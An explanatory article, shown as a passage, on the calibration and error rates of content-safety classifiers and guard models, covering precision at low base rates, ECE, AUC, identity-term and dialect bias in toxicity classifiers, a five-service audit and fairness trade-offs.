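# Calibration and error rates of learned content-safety classifiers trained on web-scale data

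## How a safety classifier makes errors and what calibration means

A content-safety classifier is a trained model that scores a text for harm so that its operator can flag, block or remove the text. The operator's policy defines harm, which commonly includes hate speech, threats, encouragement of self-harm and instructions for building weapons. People and chatbots produce far more text than any staff could read, so companies use classifiers for much of the sorting. Classifiers make errors, and make more of them on some kinds of text than on others. Their scores range from 0 to 1 but often can't be read as the probability that a text is harmful. Both problems arise largely because the examples a classifier learned from differ from the texts it later scores.

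Developers use these classifiers to filter training data and to check the finished service. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to write from an enormous collection of web pages. Before that training begins, developers may run a pretraining filter, which is a rule or classifier that removes unwanted pages. In the finished service, a classifier checks what users type and what the model writes back. This classifier is often a guard model, a language model fine-tuned (trained further, on a narrower set of examples) to classify the prompts or responses of another language model as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) separates prompt moderation, which classifies the user's request, from response moderation, which classifies the reply given the request. The two labels can differ, since a model may refuse a dangerous request.

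Social networks and comment sections also use safety classifiers on text written by people, though rarely alone. Many companies have built hybrid systems in which software flags suspicious posts for human moderators, according to *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020).

### From labelled examples to a decision

Building a classifier starts with a sample of texts and a label for each one, harmful or benign, usually from human annotators. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output is high for the texts with a harmful label and low for the rest. The raw output is a logit, a number that can take any value, and a fixed function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

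score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12.

A guard model is a language model, so it produces a logit for every word or word fragment it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual way to turn these logits into a score, which is to take only those of the two label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescale them into probabilities that add up to one. If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 higher than the logit for "safe", the score is again 0.88.

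The operator turns scores into decisions by choosing a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more benign ones. Real classifiers score some benign texts higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold can catch every harmful text without flagging some benign ones.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a chatbot service produces one million outputs, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the benign ones. Each output falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful or benign and whether the classifier flags it.

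| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Benign | 9,990 (false positives) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

All the standard error rates are ratios of these cells. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The miss rate is the remaining 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that the classifier flags, 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all texts that are harmful, 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 950 out of 10,940, or about 8.7%. A moderator reviewing the flagged texts would read between eleven and twelve for each harmful one.

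Nothing has gone wrong with the classifier here. The benign outputs outnumber the harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small fraction of them swamps the correct flags. The general formula appears in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, where the same trouble arises. With base rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

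In that paper, at a base rate of 1%, a single detector had a precision of 57%, while a combination of several detectors had 13%, because the combination's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. If recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed while harm becomes rarer, precision falls towards zero.

Some sensitive categories have base rates below 0.1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. The purpose of detecting these messages is to respond well to people in distress, but the same arithmetic applies. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 4.5% on the suicide category and 0.9% on psychosis and mania. OpenAI compares this to medical screening, where even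 a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides the whole problem. The classifier in the example is right about 950 + 989,010 outputs, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A program that flagged nothing at all would be right about all 999,000 benign outputs, for an accuracy of 99.9%. The useless program wins. For this reason researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

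F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either one is low. It is about 0.16 in the example and zero for the program that flags nothing.

To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.095%, roughly a tenth of the assumed rate. Whether higher precision is worth losing some recall depends on what happens after a flag. If people investigate each alert, false alarms take up their time and, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out, can tire them into ignoring true ones. If a flag only sends the text to a second, slower classifier, 9% precision may be tolerable.

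### What it means for a score to be calibrated

Error rates describe the decisions that come out at one threshold. Calibration concerns the scores themselves. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the texts that it scores 0.8, about 80% are harmful, and so on for every other score. Writing f(X) for the score of a randomly chosen text X, and Y = 1 when the text is harmful, the condition is

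P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s, for every s between 0 and 1

No single text can show whether a classifier's probabilities are calibrated. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of calibration to weather forecasting and reproduces a table of rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of the forecasts put the chance of rain at 40 to 49%, and it rained after eight of them, or 53%. The forecaster had slightly underestimated the chance of rain, and it took many days of forecasts to find that out.

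Calibration matters because it lets an operator calculate a threshold instead of searching for one. Silva Filho and colleagues show that if a false flag is four times as bad as a miss, the best threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. At a score of 0.8, flagging has a 20% chance of an error with weight 4, and letting the text through has an 80% chance of an error with weight 1, so the expected loss is 0.8 either way. Above that score, flagging has the lower expected loss. The calculation fails if text scored 0.8 actually has a 30% chance of being harmful.

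Work on neural networks mostly uses a slightly different definition, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). It uses the model's confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the label it picks. A classifier that gives a text a harm score of 0.1 labels it "safe" with confidence 0.9. Under this definition, a model is calibrated if a share p of the labels it picks with confidence p are correct.

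Since scores hardly ever repeat exactly, measuring any of this requires grouping them into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) goes back to Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. In the form that Guo and colleagues use, it is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the number of all verdicts, acc(b) is the share of verdicts in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Take an invented set of 1,000 verdicts. With two labels to choose from, confidence never falls below 0.5, so three equal bins cover the range.

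| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 100 | 0.60 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 200 | 0.75 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 700 | 0.95 | 595 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.070 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.095, or 9.5%. A reliability diagram plots average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point or bar per bin. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. All three points here fall below it, so the model is overconfident. Points above it would mean underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many verdicts each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few texts.

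Liu and colleagues write that an ECE above 10% is typically considered poor. Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for their own LLaDA-Guard.

One of ECE's blind spots matters a good deal for safety, because it can hide overconfidence in "harmful" verdicts. Suppose that the 700 verdicts in the top bin consist of 600 "safe" verdicts, 90% of them correct, and 100 "harmful" verdicts, 55% of them correct, all with an average confidence of 0.95. The gap is 0.05 for the "safe" verdicts and 0.40 for the "harmful" ones, but only 0.10 for the whole bin, because most of its verdicts are "safe". The original version of ECE, from Naeini and colleagues, avoids this mixing. It sorts texts by the predicted probability of the positive class (here, harm) and compares that probability with the share of positives in each bin, so confident "harmful" and confident "safe" verdicts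 fall at opposite ends of the scale. A published ECE for a guard model may use either version, and values from the two are not interchangeable.

The number of bins also affects the result, and Silva Filho and colleagues warn that the effect can be large. It was small in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, which recomputed the ECE of its combined image detector with 5 to 50 bins and got values between 4.2% and 4.8%.

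Large neural networks usually err by being overconfident, and Guo and colleagues attribute this to training, which minimises a loss that penalises low probability on the correct label. Once the network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by pushing the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, and it continues to do so even when the network's accuracy on new examples no longer justifies them. On one task with 100 categories of images, a small network of an older design had an ECE of 4.9%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. Much of this overconfidence is easy to correct. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, reduced the larger network's ECE to 1.3%.

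### Ranking is a separate ability

A classifier can rank texts correctly by harmfulness and still assign them the wrong probabilities. The standard measure of ranking is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk scores in criminal justice, interprets AUC as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no separation. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUC unchanged, so, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes, AUC does not measure calibration.

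Suppose a classifier gives every harmful text a score of 0.51 and every benign text 0.49, a version of an example in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023). Its AUC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 produces no errors. But its probabilities are badly calibrated, because it is always right and only 51% confident, which gives an ECE of 0.49.

A classifier that gave every output of the chatbot service the same score, 0.001, would have an ECE of zero, because exactly 0.1% of those outputs are harmful. Its AUC would be 0.5, and it would be useless as a filter because no threshold could separate harmful outputs from safe ones. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier is useful, especially where harm is rare and a classifier can get a low ECE by scoring every output as almost certainly safe.

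Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. On simulated data, Naeini and colleagues trained a classifier with an AUC of 1.00, an accuracy of 99% and an ECE of 0.14. Their recalibration method, which adjusts the scores without changing the classifier, cut the ECE to 0.00 and left AUC and accuracy unchanged. But *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) sets out the proof that no order-preserving recalibration of a single score can improve AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

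A weakness of AUC is that it averages over all thresholds, while a service runs at one. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. At the default threshold, it had 76.9% recall and a 15.3% false-positive rate. When they raised the threshold until at most 1% of benign texts were flagged, recall fell to 13.8%. Without the written reasoning, recall at the same 1% limit was 40.0%. Reasoning had pushed nearly all the scores to the extremes, including those for wrong verdicts, so raising the threshold could no longer separate mistaken flags from correct ones. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the same problem in a newer guard, where 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, which left almost no room to set a threshold.

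The classifier with 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate looks optimistic compared with these figures. In the same stream of a million outputs, precision would be 3.8% with 40.0% recall and 1.4% with 13.8% recall. A ROC curve would not show this low precision, because neither of its axes involves the base rate. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue for plotting precision against recall instead whenever negatives far outnumber positives.

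### How a sample can mislead

Developers measure every quantity above on a sample of labelled texts, and the results apply to other texts only to the extent that the sample resembles them. The sample may differ in its proportion of harmful texts, its topics, its writers or its labels. *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets* includes a similar checklist, with separate tests for class distribution, authors, topics and annotators.

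The share of harmful texts in a collected sample will almost certainly differ from the share in the live stream. A random sample of 10,000 texts from a stream with a base rate of 0.1% would contain about ten harmful ones, too few to learn from, so collectors search for harmful texts and end up with a much higher share of them. If the harmful and benign texts in the sample are otherwise typical of those in the stream, recall and the false-positive rate will be the same in both, but precision and calibration will not. On a test set that is half harmful, the classifier from the example would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97, compared with 8.7% and 0.16 in the live stream. Its scores would also be much too high in the stream, though an operator who knows both base rates can correct them with a formula.

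A mismatch in topics or writers does more damage, because it changes recall and the false-positive rate. Vidgen and Derczynski, who reviewed 63 public datasets for training abuse classifiers, cite earlier findings that such datasets have "systematic biases towards certain types and targets of abuse" and that Twitter is the most studied platform. A classifier can learn to treat the habits of one site, or of a few prolific users, as signs of abuse. The overall false-positive rate can hide this problem. If 5% of benign texts come from one group of writers, and the classifier flags 10% of those texts but only about 0.5% of the rest, the overall rate is still about 1%.

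Labels are the hardest of these to check. They record annotators' judgments, and annotators often disagree about abuse, as Vidgen and Derczynski report. If annotators share a misunderstanding, say of a joke or a reclaimed slur, the classifier learns it from the training set. Because the same people labeled the test set, the mistake is then scored as correct. Outsiders can seldom tell how much these problems affect a given dataset, since its makers often don't say how they sampled the texts.

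## Toxicity classifiers trained on online comments: errors on identity terms and dialect

Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for toxicity, makes unusually well-documented errors that follow from the comments it learned from. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The *New York Times* and Vox Media used it in their comment systems. Jigsaw also published two large collections of labelled comments, which outside researchers have used to build and test their own classifiers. One comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and the other from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that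 has since closed.

### How a word comes to count as abuse

Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traces the problem to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) shows the same imbalance in toxicity rates, which were 57.4% for the 868 comments containing "gay" and 9.6% for all 159,686 comments.

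A simplified model shows how these numbers affect training. Suppose the model computes the logit by adding a weight for each word to a starting value, and that only the word "gay" carries any information.

1. For a comment without informative words, the training loss is lowest at a score of about 0.096, the overall share of toxic comments. The logit is −2.24.
2. For a comment containing "gay", the loss is lowest at a score of 0.574, which is a logit of 0.30.
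3. To get from the first logit to the second, training has to give "gay" a weight of about 2.54.
4. "I am a gay man" contains no other informative word, so it scores 0.57, and a threshold of 0.5 flags it.

In real comments, insults and swear words take up some of the weight that a classifier would otherwise give to "gay". Dixon and colleagues used convolutional neural networks, which can use neighbouring words and so could in principle have learned to tell "I am a gay man" from an insult. But the whole dataset held only about 370 benign comments containing "gay", so misclassifying them added little to the training loss. Short comments were also toxic more often than long ones, which pushed up the toxicity score of a five-word sentence.

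The score of 0.57 is well calibrated on this collection, because about 57% of its comments containing "gay" are toxic. It is no longer calibrated on a forum where people mostly use the word to talk about themselves.

A word can lead a classifier to wrongly flag comments even if most comments containing it are not toxic. "Muslim" occurred in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% of all comments, so only about 19% of the comments containing it were toxic. In the simplified model, the word would raise the score of an otherwise neutral comment from 0.10 to 0.19, too little to flag it. But it would raise the score of a comment that would otherwise get 0.35 to about 0.54.

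### Template sentences and extra benign examples

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences with a slot for an identity term, a word that names a social group. Some templates were benign ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all …"). Filling the slots with about 50 terms produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so if the false-positive rate is higher for "gay" than for "Canadian", only the term can be responsible. The overall measure adds up the gaps between each term's false-positive rate, FPR_t, and the rate for the whole test set:

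false-positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

A second sum does the same for miss rates.

As a remedy, the researchers added benign sentences from Wikipedia articles for the terms used most disproportionately in toxic comments. They added enough for each term's toxic share to match that of the whole dataset within each range of comment lengths. They assumed that article text is benign, and in a check of 1,000 samples, 99.5% were. They added 4,620 texts to the 127,820 original training comments. To test whether more data alone would help, they also trained a control model with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles instead. They trained each version ten times.

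| | Original data | Random additions | Targeted additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive equality difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Miss-rate equality difference | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The targeted additions cut the false-positive gaps by 29% with almost no loss in ranking performance, but sizeable gaps remained. The random additions didn't help. Zhang and colleagues report the same sums divided by ten, which suggests that the original figures are totals over the ten training runs. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11.

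Zhang and colleagues did slightly better by weighting training examples unequally instead of adding text. In a version that ignores comment length, a benign comment containing "gay" counts 0.904/0.426 = 2.1 times and a toxic one 0.096/0.574 = 0.17 times, so that 9.6% of the weighted comments with "gay" are toxic, the same share as everywhere else. On the Wikipedia data, weighting brought the false-positive sum to 4.80, compared with 5.29 for added text.

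Both remedies prepare a classifier for a population in which identity terms are unrelated to toxicity. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, treating the real data as a biased sample from an ideal world without discrimination. On a real site where gay people attract more abuse than others, the corrected scores may therefore underestimate the probability that a comment mentioning them is toxic.

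### Separating the two directions of error

Template sentences are short and obvious, and people mention identities in ways that no list of terms covers. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) therefore had people label 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments for toxicity, and also label 450,000 of those comments for the identities mentioned.

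Borkan and colleagues also use measures that don't depend on a threshold. They call the comments that mention a given identity the subgroup and the rest the background, and compute AUC on three selections of comments.

| Measure | Benign comments from | Toxic comments from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | The classifier separates toxic from benign poorly within the subgroup |
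| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | subgroup | background | Benign comments that mention the identity score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | background | subgroup | Toxic comments that mention the identity score too low, so misses are likely |

In the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" on the template sentences was 0.43. A value below 0.5 means that a benign sentence containing the word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group. The value for "gay" was 0.57. In the sixth version, which Jigsaw trained with the method of Dixon and colleagues, the values were 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay".

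The subgroup AUC for both words was 0.98 even in the first version. The classifier separated toxic from benign sentences about gay people well, but it scored both too high. A separate, higher threshold for those sentences would have prevented most of the errors, which no single threshold for all sentences could have done.

The improvement was smaller on real comments and appeared mainly in short ones, where Jigsaw had added most of the benign text. Across comments of all lengths, there was much less change. Results did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no benign text.

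Rebalancing the data can also raise false-positive rates on comments both with and without identity mentions. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, trained classifiers on the original Civil Comments data and on a sample with equal numbers of toxic and benign comments, both with and without identity mentions. This raised the toxic share of the training set from 8% to 50%. In one of their neural networks, the false-positive rate rose from 3% to 11% on comments that mention an identity and from 1% to 6% on the others. The ratio between the two rates fell, but the gap grew from two percentage points to five. Dixon and colleagues had avoided this by matching the toxic share of comments containing each term to the dataset's overall share instead of to 50%.

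### Prolific authors and dialect

Datasets of tweets had further biases because their creators often searched for abuse instead of sampling at random. Searching for sexist tweets with a few words, for example, produces a sample in which those words and related topics seem to signal sexism. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that this bias was strongest in datasets built by such focused sampling, and that classifiers scored much lower when it was reduced. A few prolific authors can also distort a sample. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, cite Wiegand's finding that a tiny number of authors had written most of the sexist and racist tweets in one hate-speech dataset.

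Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in the datasets they studied, and that classifiers learned this association. In an experiment, telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Some of the association therefore came from annotators misjudging tweets, and labelling more tweets the same way would have strengthened it.

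These findings are several years old, but a November 2025 test suggests that the dialect problem persists in at least one widely used model. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on a dataset from a public Jigsaw competition, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African American English tweets and 0.148 for the standard American English tweets. For "identity hate", a separate output of the model, the averages were 0.046 and 0.005.

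The comparison has weak points, most of which Ghimire acknowledges. Another model had assigned the dialects, no person had checked the tweets for toxicity, and the false-positive rates were calculated as if all 20,000 were benign. The two sets also contain different tweets, so some of the difference may come from what people wrote about or how much they swore. The same paper compares two sentences that differ by one word. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" scored 0.90, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second. Dialect and topic can't explain this difference, though it is only one pair of sentences.

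### The end of Perspective

Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool as reasons, and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

In their 2026 review of the service's history, Hartmann and colleagues criticise how researchers came to rely on its scores. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, so they don't match the share of toxic comments on any real site. If a score of 0.7, a threshold some researchers used, meant a 70% chance of toxicity in a half-toxic sample, the odds of toxicity there would be 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. On a site where 8% of comments are toxic, and the comments are otherwise similar, the odds would fall to 2.33 × 0.08/0.92 = 0.20, a probability of about 17%.

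Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update, so scores from different years were not comparable. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

Some of Perspective's errors will persist after it shuts down. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and its creators warn in the documentation of bias towards vulnerable minorities. Developers have also used Perspective to filter training text for language models. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can continue to study them.

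### An audit of five commercial services

Most of the research so far concerned Jigsaw's models and open academic ones. In a 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues tested whether commercial services made the same mistakes. The audit covered Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and the text moderation in Google's Natural Language API. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, so the results apply to the services as they were then.

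The researchers used four datasets of English text. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit, and Civil Comments has the longer texts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or open insults. For example, one sentence in ToxiGen ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. A language model generated much of ToxiGen. The researchers balanced the datasets between hateful and benign texts, both overall and for each of eight groups.

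Their first experiment measured errors on each dataset. Each cell gives the false-positive rate and then the miss rate, in percent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |
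| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |

The miss rate the audit reports for OpenAI on ToxiGen is doubtful. The audit also reports an accuracy of 70.3%, which, combined with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, implies a miss rate of about 54% on a balanced dataset.

Amazon and OpenAI did best overall. Amazon was the most accurate on Civil Comments and SBIC, and OpenAI had the highest AUC on HateXplain and ToxiGen. Google did worst, mainly because it flagged so much benign text. Perspective's results show how much a familiar dataset can inflate a classifier's score. Its AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments, which was published by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, and between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets.

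All five services missed much of the implicit hate. Perspective usually scored hateful texts in ToxiGen higher than benign ones (its AUC was 82.9%), but it missed three quarters of the hateful texts because their scores fell below the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that threshold settings caused some of the errors, and they criticise most of the providers for giving customers little or no help in choosing a threshold.

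The audit mostly reports pinned AUC instead of error rates for individual groups. Dixon and colleagues introduced this measure to compare groups. It is calculated on a set of texts in which half concern the group and half are drawn at random from the whole dataset. Borkan and colleagues later warned that differences between groups in the share of toxic texts affect the measure, but the balanced datasets should limit that problem. These are the values for ToxiGen, in percent, where 50 means no better than chance.

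| Service | Asian | Black | Disability | Female | Jewish | Latinx | LGBTQIA+ | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80 | 68 | 80 | 86 | 77 | 71 | 69 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 86 | 87 | 93 | 82 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| Perspective | 85 | 75 | 82 | 90 | 81 | 72 | 73 | 86 |
| Microsoft | 65 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 64 | 57 | 49 | 61 |
| Google | 75 | 66 | 41 | 76 | 49 | 73 | 57 | 50 |

Microsoft's service could not separate hateful from benign texts about LGBTQIA+ people, and Google's could not do so for texts about Jewish people, Muslims or people with disabilities. The audit gives only a few error rates for single groups, and these are extreme. Google flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half were benign, and its false-positive rate reached 99% for the worst-affected group. Most services often missed hate against people with disabilities, and Microsoft's in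 particular missed hate against Asian and Latinx people. But the order of the groups changes with the dataset. On HateXplain, OpenAI had its highest value, 95%, for texts about LGBTQIA+ people.

A low value for one group could simply mean that its texts were harder to judge. The second experiment avoided this problem by changing only the identity term, as Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues did in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019). They had noticed that toxicity classifiers flagged "Some people are gay" but not "Some people are straight". Hartmann and colleagues built 34 pairs of identity terms, such as "Muslim" and "Christian", and swapped them in template sentences and in real posts from HateXplain. Replacing a majority term with "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. Terms for Latinx people mostly lowered it, which is consistent with the services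 missing hate against them. OpenAI's scores changed least. Scores from Amazon's service, otherwise among the best, changed most for terms for Muslims and Jews in benign sentences.

For the third experiment, the researchers estimated how much each word had contributed to a wrong verdict. The method hides words and queries the service again and again, and it alone took more than a million queries. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "hindu" contributed strongly to false positives, and positive words such as "lucky" and "health" to misses. Two of the researchers then sorted about 2,000 errors by hand. Among the false positives:

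- Counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate and often quotes it, made up 6% to 9%, depending on the service.
- Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, made up 10% for OpenAI, 6% for Amazon, 4% for Microsoft and none for Google and Perspective.
- Other non-hateful uses of slurs made up between 5% for Google and 23% for Perspective.
- Neutral sentences that merely mention a group made up between 6% for Perspective and 27% for Microsoft.

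Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses. All these figures are shares of each service's errors. They don't show how often a service flags counter-speech or reclaimed slurs, because the researchers did not count the cases it judged correctly. The researchers also found errors in the datasets' labels, judging 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful.

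### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

An operator who wants to treat groups equally could aim for equal precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group a comment mentions. The operator could instead aim for equal false positive and false negative rates, so that benign comments are equally likely to be flagged across groups and toxic ones are equally likely to be missed. If the groups have different rates of toxicity, an imperfect classifier generally can't achieve both.

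The reason is a formula that Chouldechova (2017) used in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper on predicting reoffending. It follows from the earlier formula for precision, P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F), with base rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F. Multiplying out and moving the terms with F to one side gives

(1 − π)F = πR × (1 − P)/P

Dividing by 1 − π gives

F = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − P)/P] × R

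If P and R are the same for two groups, F has to differ whenever π does.

The Civil Comments data provide realistic base rates for two hypothetical groups of comments. Borkan and colleagues report that 28% of the comments mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

| | Base rate 28% | Base rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal precision and recall** | | |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
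| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| **Equal error rates** | | |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 3% |
| Precision | 91% | 70% |

If precision and recall are equal across the two groups, a benign comment about homosexuality is about 4.5 times as likely to be flagged as a benign comment in the other group. If the error rates are equal instead, 9% of the flags on comments about homosexuality are mistakes, compared with 30% in the other group. The operator could equalize both precision, at 80%, and the false-positive rate, at 1.7%, but only if the classifier caught just 18% of the abuse in comments about homosexuality while catching 80% in the other group.

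Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for the scores themselves. If scores are calibrated within a group, their average equals the group's base rate. Suppose that toxic comments have the same average score, s₁, in both groups, and that benign comments have the same average score, s₀. Then each group must satisfy

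π = πs₁ + (1 − π)s₀, or π/(1 − π) = s₀/(1 − s₁)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the base rates would have to be the same too, unless the classifier is perfect, with s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears when base rates are equal, because equal error rates then produce equal precision. The audit's datasets were balanced for every group, so the conflict does not explain the gaps the audit found. It also does not justify flagging "I am a gay man", since better training data can remove much of that error without making anything else worse.

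Which measure an operator should equalize across groups depends on what a flag does. If the service deletes flagged comments automatically, equal false-positive rates make benign comments equally likely to be deleted whichever group they mention. If moderators review every flag, unequal false-positive rates do less damage, and equal precision lets moderators trust flags equally for each group. An operator most worried about the targets of abuse might put equal recall first. The base rates also need checking because they come from labelled samples. If annotators mistook reclaimed slurs for abuse, the measured base rate is too high, and precision that appears equal across groups is actually unequal.

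The choice matters less when the classifier is more accurate. At 95% precision and 80% recall in both groups, the false-positive rates in the example would be 1.6% and 0.4%, a gap of just over one percentage point instead of six.

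## Filters that clean web text before a language model is trained

Developers use the same kinds of classifier that wrongly flag "I am a gay man" to select the text that language models learn from. They run these pretraining filters over hundreds of millions of pages, mostly from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. Nobody notices when a filter drops a page from a training set, whereas someone whose comment disappears can complain. Developers also seldom label a sample of what they removed, so researchers know far more about how much these filters remove than about how often they are wrong.

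### One page, four filters

Suppose a sexual-health clinic has a page of advice for gay teenagers. Four common types of filter would treat it differently.

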